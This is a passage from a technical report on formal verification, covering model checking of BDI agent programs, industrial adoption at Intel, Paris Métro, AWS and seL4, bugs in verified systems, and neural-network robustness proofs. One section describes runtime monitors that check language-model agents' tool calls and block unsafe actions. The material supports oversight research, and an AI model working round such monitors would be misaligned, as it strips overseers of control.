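The engineer therefore doesn't have to predict how the world will behave, because an agent that satisfies the formula whatever it perceives will also satisfy it for the perceptions that actually occur. But the check also includes impossible combinations of perceptions, such as being at the ward and at the charger at once, and these can produce false alarms.

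The formulas also change from □ ¬bad (nothing bad ever happens) to □ B ¬bad, where B means "the agent believes". Dennis and colleagues argue that it is crucial to prove that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. This is a sensible standard for software that replaces a pilot, since people judge pilots partly on what they knew. But an agent that fails to register a warning can easily satisfy such a formula, because it never forms the belief that would make its action wrong.

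### A counterexample for the delivery robot

The BDI program for the hospital robot gave each intention a turn, which left the robot dithering between the ward and the charger. Suppose an engineer wants to rule out half of that behaviour. Once the robot believes that its battery is low, it must not drive on towards the ward. With D for "the robot does", the formula is:

□ (B battery(low) → ¬D move_towards(ward12))

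Leaving out the steps that only set up subgoals, the checker explores states like these:

```
S0  believes battery(ok); intends to deliver
 |
 |-- perceives no change
 |     S1  moves towards ward 12          formula holds
 |
 |-- perceives battery(low)
       S2  believes battery(low);
           intends to deliver and to recharge
        |
        |  recharging has its turn
       S3  moves towards the charger      formula holds
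        |
        |  delivery has its turn
       S4  moves towards ward 12          formula violated
```

The counterexample is the run S0, S2, S3, S4. A test drive would reveal the fault only if the battery happened to run low during a delivery, whereas the checker supplies "battery(low)" at every point where the robot could perceive it. Making recharging atomic prevents this run, provided that the interpreter starts the recharging plan at once.

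The corrected program could still leave the robot stranded. To prove that the battery never runs out, the engineer has to assume that the gauge is accurate, that the warning comes early enough and that the charger is free. Dennis and colleagues want engineers to write such assumptions as separate logical statements, where users can see them, instead of leaving them implicit in a model.

Trying every combination of perceptions takes a lot of computation. Five yes-or-no perceptions have 32 combinations, so if the robot takes in information six times during a run, there are 32⁶, or about a billion, possible input sequences. With ten perceptions, there are about 10¹⁸. The checker saves work when two runs lead to the same state, but an agent's beliefs and intentions record part of its history, so runs with different inputs often lead to different states.

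### Knowledge and strategy in MCMAS

MCMAS, an open-source checker from Imperial College London, checks what agents know and what they could achieve. The engineer describes several agents in a special modelling language. As in Wooldridge's proofs about messages, an agent knows whatever must be true given its current state.

For two robots that share a charger, an engineer could ask:

⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ □ (battery_A > 0 ∧ battery_B > 0)

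This means that robots A and B have a joint strategy that keeps both batteries from running out, whatever anyone else does. Agent JPF can't check whether such a strategy exists, because it examines what a given program does, not what a better program could do. MCMAS also stores whole sets of states in compressed form, which often lets it cover far more states than a tool that visits them one by one. But it checks a hand-made model, so the robots' real software may contain errors that the model lacks.

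The applied studies also used SPIN and Uppaal, a checker for systems with clocks.

| Tool | What it searches | What a formula can mention | Main weakness for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent JPF | The agent program itself | Beliefs, goals, intentions, actions | Slow, and can't measure time |
| MCMAS | A hand-made model of several agents | Knowledge and strategies | The model may differ from the program |
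| SPIN | A hand-made model of communicating processes | The order of events | No built-in beliefs or goals |
| Uppaal | A hand-made model with clocks | The order and timing of events | No built-in beliefs or goals |

### Unmanned aircraft

Regulators license human pilots separately from aircraft. If software replaces the pilot, the manufacturer has to show that the software makes acceptable decisions. Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, investigated whether model checking could provide some of the evidence. They wrote a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans that taxis, takes off, navigates, avoids other aircraft and lands. They then checked it against three of Britain's Rules of the Air:

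- An aircraft must turn right if another approaches head-on.
- Near an aerodrome, it must make its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- It must not taxi without permission.

The formula for the head-on rule was:

□ (B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right))

The agent satisfied all three rules. The researchers then planted an error so that avoiding collisions no longer took priority over navigating, and the aircraft would start to turn right and then turn left. Agent JPF detected the error. Each check took minutes or hours, compared with milliseconds for a simpler SPIN model of the same behaviour.

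Webster and colleagues left out much of the real problem. They did not model flight itself, and they avoided rules that specify heights or distances. They used simple Java components in place of the sensors, the navigation system and air traffic control.

The researchers also improved the agent so that it turned left when the other aircraft was already turning to its own left, since turning right would make a collision more likely. This broke the literal rule, so they rewrote the formula to allow it. A good pilot would probably turn left too, but the proof could not establish that the new formula was the right one. That depended on human judgement about the rule's purpose.

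A larger study by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, checked 23 properties, many based on interviews with experts about good piloting. The checker found that one version of the agent violated a requirement, and the researchers traced and corrected the error. This is better evidence that model checking is useful than catching a planted fault.

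The formulas were sometimes much weaker than the rules. Three separate rules, about turning right, taking all possible measures to avoid a collision and keeping a safe distance, all became:

□ (B intruderAircraft → ◇ B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

Webster and colleagues checked that if the agent believes another aircraft is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it has switched to emergency avoidance. They assumed that the sensors would detect the other aircraft and that a separate route planner would steer to the right. The check also set no deadline, so an agent that switched a minute too late would still pass. They partly addressed this with a more detailed model of the surroundings, in which they verified that the aircraft always stayed at least 500 feet from the other aircraft. That result depends on how accurately the model represents flight.

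### Vehicle platoons

A platoon is a line of vehicles that automatically follow a lead vehicle driven by a human. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends a request to the leader, which signals the vehicle behind the chosen place to open a gap of about 17 metres. Once the leader sends approval, the driver of the joining vehicle changes lane, and its computer takes control of the speed and then the steering.

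Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, used Agent JPF for the decisions of a single vehicle. One of their properties, in simplified notation, was:

□ (G join_platoon ∧ ¬B join_agreement) → □ ¬D change_lane

G marks a goal, and the formula means that if a vehicle has the goal of joining but never believes that the leader has agreed, it never starts to change lane. The check took about 12 hours even with relatively few perceptions, so checking a whole platoon with Agent JPF was infeasible.

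Kamali and colleagues modelled the whole platoon by hand in Uppaal, with a leader and three other vehicles, and left out the agents' internal reasoning. Uppaal verified each property in less than three seconds. One property was that joining always takes between 50 and 90 seconds, given engineers' estimates such as 15 to 25 seconds for a lane change. They also proved a theorem that combines the two sets of results. The theorem works only because none of their formulas mixes beliefs with time, so they could not have used it to prove, for instance, that a vehicle notices a lost connection within two seconds.

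Neither this paper nor the first aircraft paper gives state counts, so running times are the best available guide to the size of the searches. Uppaal checked a much simpler description of each agent, so the difference between 12 hours and three seconds isn't a fair comparison of the tools.

The most serious omission was delayed communication. A real platoon has to cope with late messages and break up if the delay becomes too long. When Kamali and colleagues added procedures for this to the agent, Agent JPF could no longer verify any property, so they left the procedures out. They checked the same code that controlled the vehicles in their simulator, which is an advantage over checking a hand-made model, but that code lacked a safety feature that any manufacturer would need.

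*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) later added the road space that each vehicle occupies. It still described Agent JPF as resource-heavy and unable to check timing.

### How many paths a BDI program has

Most companies would have tested their agents instead of proving anything about them. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) calculates how many tests that would take if each possible path through the program needed one.

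Their model is a tree. Each goal has j plans that could achieve it, and each plan above the lowest level has k subgoals, with ℓ actions before, between and after them. Plans at the lowest level contain only ℓ actions. If a plan fails, the agent tries another until none are left. Let S be the number of successful paths and F the number of failed ones, for a goal g or a plan p at depth d:

F(g_d) = j! × F(p_{d−1})^j

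S(g_d) = Σ_{i=1}^{j} S(p_{d−1}) × F(p_{d−1})^{i−1} × j!/(j−i)!

S(p_d) = S(g_d)^k

F(p_d) = ℓ + (F(g_d) + ℓ × S(g_d)) × (S(g_d)^k − 1)/(S(g_d) − 1)

The calculation starts from S(p_0) = 1 and F(p_0) = ℓ. A goal fails only if all j plans fail, and they can do so in j! orders. It succeeds if some plan works after i − 1 others have failed. A plan needs all its subgoals to succeed. With two plans per goal, two subgoals per plan and ℓ = 1, the numbers grow like this:

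| Depth | Goals | Actions | Successful paths | Failed paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 14 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 21 | 62 | 6.33 × 10¹² | 1.82 × 10¹³ |

Testing every path at depth 3 would take about nine months at a million tests a second. An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 billion paths.

Most of the growth comes from trying another plan after a failure. Without that feature, the tree of depth 3 has only 128 successful and 614 failed paths. Turning the feature off would make BDI agents easier to test but much less reliable. In one of Winikoff and Cranefield's examples, with three plans per goal and a 5% chance that each action fails, it reduces the chance that the main goal fails from 72% to 0.81%.

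Real programs are less regular than these trees, so Winikoff and Cranefield examined a business-process system at Daimler with 57 goals. Their lowest estimate was still about 1.6 trillion paths.

But covering every path is a very strict standard. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) repeated the analysis for branch coverage, which requires only that the tests take each branch at least once. By this standard, the tree with 62 actions needs 141 tests, while an ordinary program of that size with a realistic amount of error handling needs at most 122. BDI programs needed more tests than ordinary ones at three of the four sizes compared and fewer at the other.

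Testing an agent to the usual minimum standard is therefore feasible. But an agent's behaviour can depend on what it has already done, and these tests can miss that. A test suite with branch coverage might include one test in which the robot takes the corridor and another in which the basement route fails, but none in which it takes the corridor after wasting half its charge in the basement.

A model checker can treat many paths together, so these path counts don't show that model checking is equally hopeless. Winikoff and Cranefield considered it promising for that reason, but judged in 2014 that it worked only for quite small agent systems. They also noted that an early checker for AgentSpeak did not cover failure handling, which causes most of the growth in the number of paths.

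### Why use stayed in research

Fisher, who helped develop Agent JPF, co-authored both aircraft studies and both platoon studies. None of these four studies counts as adoption under this report's definition. Several explanations are plausible, and the evidence for them varies.

The shortage of BDI programs is well supported. Agent JPF can check an agent's actual code only if the code is in a language it supports. Webster and colleagues acknowledged that for an aircraft with existing control software, written in Ada for example, an engineer would have to write a separate model, which might not match the software. Agent JPF would then lose its main advantage over SPIN. A manufacturer could have written a new agent in Gwendolen, but would have needed a strong reason.

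The need to model an agent's surroundings by hand is a weaker explanation. SPIN and Uppaal need hand-made models too, so this can't explain why agent checkers in particular stayed in research. *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (2016) did find that model checking required more manual effort than using BDI agents to generate tests, and that larger models needed several rounds of simplification. But supplying every combination of perceptions avoids some of the modelling, though it makes the search larger.

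Learned components can't explain why model checking of agent programs stayed niche in its early years, since the aircraft and platoon studies used hand-written plans. They also don't necessarily invalidate a proof. If a robot uses a neural network to detect whether a door is open, Agent JPF can verify the robot's decision for both possible answers, though the proof doesn't cover whether the network is right. But when a learned component makes the decisions, there are no plans for Agent JPF to check. This has become a much bigger obstacle with language-model agents.

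Regulators did not create demand, at least in aviation. Webster and colleagues reported that manufacturers wanted definite rules before investing in autonomous aircraft, while regulators were reluctant to write rules for aircraft not yet flying routinely in shared airspace. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, by Costello and Xu, likewise found no clear path to certifying an aircraft that makes decisions reserved for pilots. A company that paid for a proof therefore couldn't be sure that a regulator would accept it. Manufacturers' lack of awareness is a less likely reason for the low demand, because BAE Systems and Airbus were partners in the centre that supported the early aircraft work.

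A regulator's demand alone would not have been enough, because even a willing manufacturer could not have verified a complete product with Agent JPF as it was in 2016. The platoon agent became too complex for the tool as soon as it had to handle late messages.

### Runtime checking and language-model agents

Researchers still use Agent JPF for robots. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) applied it only to the component that makes a robot's high-level decisions. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends it for a similar role and suggests translating the formulas into ordinary language, so that people without training in logic can judge whether the formulas match the requirements. Such translations could narrow the specification gap, but they don't make larger programs easier to check.

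Runtime verification avoids state explosion because it checks only the run that actually happens. A small program called a monitor compares each event with the formula as the agent runs. For the delivery robot, the monitor would only need to store whether the last battery reading was low and, if it was, could block any command to drive towards the ward. A monitor can also check the assumptions behind an earlier proof, for example by comparing the battery gauge with the measured voltage.

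The guarantee is weaker in some respects. A monitor detects a design fault only when the agent is about to make the mistake, and by then there may be no safe alternative. A robot can usually stop in a corridor, but a vehicle in a platoon can't simply stop on a motorway. A monitor also can't establish that a parcel will never arrive, because it might still arrive later, so the engineer has to replace "eventually" with a deadline, such as 30 minutes.

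Monitors suit language-model agents because they can check each tool call before the software carries it out, without access to the agent's beliefs or plans. Model checking can also cover the ordinary code around a language model if the engineer treats the model's output like a perception that could take any value. An engineer might prove that this code never sends a drive command when the battery reading is low, whatever the language model outputs. The proof would not show that the language model had chosen the correct ward. The typical corporate agent is a reasonable candidate for this approach because it follows a fixed sequence of steps.

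Testing has the same problem with paths as before. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines a path for a language-model agent as the sequence of actions and tools in a run, and notes that the number of possible paths may be infinite. It therefore borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen:

estimated paths = d + f₁² / (2f₂)

Here d is the number of different paths observed, f₁ the number observed exactly once and f₂ exactly twice. Suppose 200 test runs produce 40 different paths, 20 of them once and five twice. The estimate is 40 + 400/10 = 80 paths, so the tests have covered about half. Ecologists treat this formula as a lower bound, so the true coverage may be worse. For agents with an explicit diagram of their steps, *AgentAssay* instead counts the paths in the diagram up to a maximum length, which gives a finite upper limit. Both figures help a developer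 decide whether to keep testing, but they give no assurance about untested paths.

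## Formal verification that industry adopted

Model checking of agent programs has stayed in research, but several industries have used formal methods in products for decades. Chip makers prove that arithmetic circuits are correct, railway suppliers prove properties of the software that drives metro trains, and cloud companies check the designs of their storage systems. The organisations that paid for this work faced very expensive failures and could state exactly what they wanted to prove.

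### Intel and the division bug

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. The chip looked up each part of the answer in a table, and five of the table's entries wrongly contained zero. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374, when the correct answer is about 1.33382. Intel estimated that a typical user would see an error once in 27,000 years, but customers were angry. The company eventually offered replacements and took a charge of $475 million.

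Testing could not have ruled out every bug of this kind. A division takes two numbers of up to 64 bits each, which gives about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10²² years.

Intel therefore paid its own engineers to prove that arithmetic circuits were correct. They used symbolic simulation, which runs a model of the circuit on variables instead of particular numbers, so one run covers a huge number of inputs. A theorem prover then combined the results. For division, the property was essentially:

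computed result = round(a ÷ b)

A public standard, IEEE 754, defines floating-point rounding exactly, so the engineers did not have to argue about what the circuit should do and could reuse the specification for the next chip.

Formal verification found more than 100 logic bugs in the Pentium 4, and Intel believed that its other checks would have missed about 20 of them. In 2009 Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported that they had replaced the usual simulation tests with about 20 person-years of formal verification for the part of the Core i7 that executes basic instructions. Hardware is now probably the clearest case of adoption. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) received three comments that hardware companies have virtually no gap between research and practice.

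These proofs cover only part of what a chip does. A specification of correct division, for example, does not cover how long the division takes. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, published in 2018, stole data from processors by measuring how long operations took.

### Driverless trains in Paris

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998 with driverless trains. Its operator, RATP, commissioned the system from the engineering company Matra. Because no driver would notice a mistake, RATP and Matra had a strong reason to pay for more than testing. RATP had already used formal methods on a suburban line, where new software let trains run closer together.

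Matra wrote the safety-critical software with the B method, which produces a program and its proof together:

1. Engineers write an abstract model of the system with an invariant, a condition that must always hold. A simplified example is that no two trains are ever in the same section of track.
2. They rewrite the model in several steps, adding detail each time.
3. At each step, a tool generates small theorems to prove. Some state that every operation preserves the invariant, and others that the new version does only what the previous one allowed.
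4. A translator turns the last version into ordinary code, in this case Ada.

If an engineer forgot to require that the next section be free before a train moves into it, the theorem for that operation would be false and the proof would fail.

Jean-Raymond Abrial, who created B, later reported that the engineers wrote 115,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada, and that the tools proved about 92% of the roughly 27,800 theorems automatically. Proving the rest took people about seven months of work. Matra dropped unit tests for this software, and its engineers reported that later testing and operation revealed no bugs in it. The result is impressive, but the people who reported it had an interest in the method's success. The proof also assumed that the abstract model was right and that the sensors gave each train's true position.

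The B method spread well beyond its inventor. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues) lists later uses on Line 1 in Paris, the Canarsie line in New York and an airport shuttle at Roissy. Engineers also used B to analyse an Alstom control system that now runs on about 100 metro lines. The European railway standard EN 50128 "highly recommends" formal methods for software at the two highest safety levels. Suppliers can choose other techniques but have to justify the choice.

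Even where industry has adopted formal verification, the economic evidence is limited. Ter Beek and colleagues know of only one proper cost-benefit analysis of formal methods, and it concerns railways.

### Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, adopted formal methods because its services store other companies' data on many computers that can fail at any moment, and some bugs appear only after a rare sequence of failures. No regulator was pressing it to do so. According to its 2015 paper, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, its engineers had used formal specification and model checking since 2011.

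Engineers at Amazon Web Services used TLA+, a language by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, to describe a design as a set of states and permitted steps. They then ran a model checker on a small version of the system, such as one with three servers. In the database DynamoDB, the checker found a bug that could lose data and took at least 35 steps to appear. Design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had all missed it. Engineers typically needed two or three weeks to learn enough TLA+ to get useful results.

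AWS admitted that it did not know whether its code matched the designs it had checked. Checking only the designs gave a much weaker guarantee than the one for Line 14, but it cost far less. Unlike with Agent JPF, engineers could also try it on a single design without changing the product's programming language.

Ten years later, *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) described a wider mix of formal and semi-formal methods. AWS had added P, a language for modeling systems as state machines that exchange messages. AWS also used property-based testing, which checks a general rule on many generated inputs, and fault injection, which deliberately causes failures to see how a system responds.

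Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning* describes one such project, on ShardStore, part of Amazon's S3 storage service. The engineers wrote a simple reference model of the storage system and automatically compared its behaviour with that of the real code. This is testing rather than proof, but it keeps the specification and the code consistent as both change. AWS reserves full proofs for a few small, critical components, such as the engine that decides who may access what.

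Marc Brooker argues in Antithesis' *Scaling Correctness* that early work on correctness also speeds up delivery. This is plausible, since design errors are harder to fix late. But Antithesis sells testing tools, and Brooker has advocated formal methods for years, so the claim needs supporting figures.

Other companies have since adopted TLA+. *A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice* (2024) found that its use had surged since 2015, especially among cloud companies, which mostly apply it to early design and debugging. A review of publications can't show how many companies tried TLA+ and gave up, but it confirms that people outside its inventor's circle use it on real products.

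### The seL4 kernel

An operating-system kernel controls the computer's memory and decides which program runs when, so a bug in it can undermine everything else. seL4 is a microkernel, a very small kernel that leaves tasks such as storing files to separate programs. In 2009 its developers at the research centre NICTA completed a proof that its C code does only what a mathematical specification allows. The Australian government provided most of NICTA's funding, so no customer with a product to sell paid for the work.

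The proof has three layers: an abstract specification that states what each kernel operation does but not how, a more detailed design, and the C code. The team proved that the design allows everything the code can do, and that the specification allows everything the design can do. If the proof's assumptions hold, the code therefore never crashes or performs an unsafe operation.

| Measure | Figure |
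|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 lines |
| Assembly code | 600 lines |
| Proof, in the proof assistant Isabelle | About 200,000 lines |
| Lines of proof per line of C | About 23 |
| Total effort, including design and programming | About 25 person-years |
| Estimated effort to do it again | Under 10 person-years |

The effort figures come from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. A large part of the 25 person-years went into research, tools and libraries that a second project could reuse. If a person-year costs $150,000, the project cost about $430 per line of C, and repeating it would cost at most about $170 per line. The group later estimated $200 to $400 per line for critical software of this kind. These costs are for proofs written by people, and AI systems have made proofs cheaper since 2025.

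For comparison, Trustworthy Systems cites a rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for conventional security certification at a high level, or $8.7 million for seL4. This makes proof look cheaper than it is relative to certification, because the certification figure also covers documents and an outside evaluation that a proof does not replace. But it suggests proof can be affordable for software that would need expensive checking anyway.

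Testing and use of the kernel had revealed 16 defects in the C code before the proof began, and the proof revealed another 144.

It still rests on several assumptions:

- **Hardware.** The processor and memory work as their manuals describe.
- **Unproved code.** The assembly code, the code that starts the kernel and some operations on the processor's caches are correct.
- **Devices.** Hardware that can write directly to memory does not overwrite the kernel.
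- **Timing.** Later proofs show that the kernel prevents programs from reading each other's data, but do not rule out leaks through the time that operations take.

The seL4 proof originally assumed that the C compiler was correct. The team later removed this assumption for some processors by proving that the compiled program matches the C code. The project still tests the parts that the proof takes as given.

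Nobody has done the same for a conventional kernel because the proof would be too long. Linux has more than 30 million lines of code, so at seL4's ratio of 23 lines of proof per line of code, it would need about 700 million lines of proof. The seL4 approach is to prove a small core and use it to isolate everything else. The US defence research agency DARPA later funded a demonstration of this approach on a military drone, and the Chinese carmaker NIO has since built seL4 into the operating system of some of its electric cars.

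This use outside the original team meets the definition of adoption, but the product spread more than the practice of writing proofs. A carmaker can install seL4 without employing anyone who can write a proof, but if it changes the kernel's code, someone has to repair the proof.

### Bugs in verified systems

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each prototype keeps copies of data on several servers so that the service survives if one fails. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code, altering network messages and simulating disk errors.

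| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a client's request arrived in two pieces |
| Specification | 2 | The specification let a server carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
| The protocols for coordinating the servers | 0 | None |

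The duplicate requests illustrate the specification gap. IronFleet filtered out repeated requests, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. Without the filter, a bank could pay the same bill twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include it. Their proof was valid, but a user who assumed the usual meaning of "correctness" would have expected it to cover more.

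One of the 11 bugs crashed code generated from a verified program. The proof had ignored memory limits, and one server ran out of memory because another had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

The lack of protocol bugs in the verified systems is strong evidence that proof works where it applies. These protocols are notoriously hard to program, and users of four mature unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users.

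In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objected that the real question is which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources. He was right that the study can't answer this. A team that spent years on a proof might have removed most of the protocol bugs by testing for that long instead. But his objection doesn't affect the finding about where the remaining bugs were.

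An earlier study of compilers found a similar pattern. Fonseca and colleagues report that the study uncovered more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. According to the seL4 project, the testers found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler but none in those of CompCert. By 2011 they could no longer make CompCert's development version produce wrong code, despite using about six years of computing time.

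### Can anyone trust a proof that nobody reads?

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had predicted a much bleaker future for program proofs in their 1979 article *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, not just because someone has written down a proof. Colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result in their own work, which exposes many mistakes.

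They thought proofs of programs would never get such attention, because the proofs are long, dull and of no use for proving anything else. A computer's output of "verified" would therefore deserve little confidence. They added that the specifications of real software are long and messy, and that programs change constantly, so any proof would soon be out of date.

The article by De Millo and colleagues infuriated some computer scientists. Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of program proofs, called it a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages. Lamport replied that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that a general election can't decide which. This was true but missed part of the point, since De Millo and colleagues were asking how people could know that a long proof had no mistakes.

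Proof assistants largely defeat the argument that proofs need readers. Isabelle checks the seL4 proof with a small core program that many other projects also rely on, so nobody has to read all 200,000 lines. Experts can concentrate on the checker and the specification, which are much shorter. seL4 also disproves the prediction that nobody would verify a useful operating-system kernel.

The objections about specifications and changing programs have proved more accurate. A proof assistant can't detect that a specification omits a ban on duplicate requests, so people still need to read and discuss specifications. The tool that reported success after a crash also shows that a "verified" message can be worthless, although the fault was in an auxiliary program, not the part that checks proofs.

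In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised a separate objection, that a proof can establish facts about a program as a mathematical object but never about a physical computer, which may overheat or have a faulty chip. Many computer scientists replied that no competent engineer had claimed otherwise. Fetzer's point is correct, but it applies equally to the mathematics used to design a bridge, and engineers deal with it by testing materials and stating their assumptions.

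### How aviation gives credit for proofs

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe accept the DO-178C standard as a way to show that aircraft software is safe enough. The standard assigns software to one of five levels, from A, where a failure could cause a catastrophe, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, many of which concern reviews and tests.

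DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in 2011, lets a manufacturer use proofs to meet some of these objectives. Suppose the software must never extend the flaps above a certain speed. Under the ordinary rules, engineers test this requirement at various speeds and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

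With DO-333, they can instead prove for all speeds that:

speed > limit → ¬extend_flaps

To get credit for this proof, the manufacturer must justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never declares a false property true, and state all assumptions. It must also show that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended code, because coverage measurements would normally help reveal such gaps. If the proof concerns the source code, the manufacturer needs evidence that the compiled program behaves the same way. The manufacturer must still run some tests on the real hardware.

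Before DO-333 existed, Airbus replaced unit tests with proofs for some A380 software, using Caveat, a tool from the French atomic energy commission. It hoped to reduce the cost of required testing. This is a more reliable incentive than a general wish for quality, because the manufacturer can compare the cost of a proof with the cost of the tests it replaces.

DO-333 allows proofs but does not require them. It also gives credit only for proofs of requirements that are already written, so it could not fill the gap that Costello and Xu found for aircraft that make a pilot's decisions.

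### What users and experts see as barriers

Garavel and colleagues invited 170 prominent experts in formal methods to take part in their survey in June 2020, and 130 did. Of these, 64% called the impact of formal methods on industrial software development a partial success and 29% a partial failure. 27% thought the methods were ready for extensive use in industry, and 68% thought they were ready to a limited extent. The experts could choose up to 12 barriers to wider adoption, and the table shows some of their answers.

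| Barrier | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack proper training in formal methods | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Formal methods do not fit properly into industrial design processes | 66.9% |
| Formal methods are hard to learn | 63.8% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
| Certification processes do not properly include formal methods | 46.9% |
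| Formal methods cost too much for no perceived immediate benefit | 26.9% |
| Other approaches to software quality work better | 13.1% |

These experts had built their careers on formal methods, so unsurprisingly, few of them thought other approaches were better. They were also more likely to blame a lack of training than the cost of the methods. Managers who had considered formal methods and decided against them might well blame cost more often than training.

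*Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2018) surveyed a broader group through online forums, mailing lists and personal contacts. It received 216 responses between August 2017 and March 2019. Half of the respondents had used formal methods in practice, as engineers or consultants. The response rate was 1% to 2%, and people interested in the subject were more likely to answer.

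Respondents to Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey rated scalability, the ability to handle large systems, as the toughest problem, followed by skills and education. More than 70% of those who had used model checking called scalability a tough challenge. More experienced respondents tended to rate the obstacles as harder, but were also more likely to plan further use of formal methods. Private interest motivated respondents much more than regulators did. This finding fits AWS better than railways, but it may partly reflect who answers such surveys.

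Many of these barriers are old. Gleirscher and Marmsoler compared their results with a British study from the early 1990s and found that difficult mathematics and resistance to new processes were still problems. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) repeats the main barriers from the 2020 expert survey and adds poor documentation and inconsistent terminology between tools.

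In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who had worked on program proofs and analysed 29 of the interviews. Most were researchers, and 17 had helped to develop the tools they used, but nearly all the interviews covered industrial projects. Ten interviewees raised costs when asked about barriers, and one called verification "ridiculously expensive".

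Brugger and colleagues also found proof maintenance to be a major barrier, whereas Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents had ranked it the least difficult. These findings are compatible because the earlier survey covered all formal methods. After changing a program, an engineer can often just rerun a model checker, but may have to repair a hand-written proof line by line. In the earlier survey too, theorem prover users were among those most worried about maintenance.

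When asked where verification is useful, 22 of the 29 interviewees mentioned how critical the software is. Eleven thought verification was infeasible or of limited use without well-defined requirements. Intel's division circuits and the trains on Line 14 were critical and had well-defined requirements. Many other kinds of software are just as critical, but nobody has defined their correct behaviour as clearly as that of division.

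## Proofs about neural networks

Researchers who verify neural networks usually prove something weaker than correctness, most often that small changes to an input can't change the network's answer. Most of the field's early work concerned this property for images, according to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). Proving correctness requires a definition of the right answer. Intel could prove that its chips divide correctly because a public standard defines the right answer for division, but no standard defines what an open door looks like in a photograph.

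### Local robustness

A trained network is a long arithmetic formula. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers fixed during training, called parameters, then adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. This function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

Suppose the hospital robot uses a network to tell from a camera image whether a door is open. The network computes one score for "open" and one for "shut", and the higher score wins. If x₀ is a photograph of an open door, the network is locally robust at x₀ when:

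for every image x: (|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i) → open(x) > shut(x)

Each xᵢ is one colour value of one pixel, and ε is the largest change allowed. With ε = 1/255, each value can move by at most one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. Even then, there are too many possible images to test them all. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and each can rise, fall or stay the same, which gives about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images.

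A proof of local robustness covers one photograph and its near-copies, so it doesn't apply to a photograph of the next door along the corridor. Robustness is also different from accuracy. A network that answers "open" to every image is robust at every photograph of an open door, even though it misclassifies every closed door.

### Bounds for a three-neuron network

The simplest way to prove robustness is interval arithmetic, which calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take. Suppose a much simpler door detector has two light readings, x₁ and x₂, and three neurons:

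h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = ReLU(½h₁ + ½h₂)

The robot treats the door as open if y is above 90. The readings are 100 and 40, and each could be off by up to 1.

1. x₁ lies between 99 and 101, and x₂ between 39 and 41.
2. h₁ lies between 99 + 39 = 138 and 101 + 41 = 142. h₂ lies between 99 − 41 = 58 and 101 − 39 = 62.
3. y lies between ½(138 + 58) = 98 and ½(142 + 62) = 102.

Since 98 is above 90, the detector is robust for these readings. But the bounds are looser than necessary. In this network y always equals x₁, so its true range is 99 to 101. For y to reach 98, x₂ would have to be 39 in h₁ and 41 in h₂ at the same time. Interval arithmetic allows this because it treats h₁ and h₂ as unrelated.

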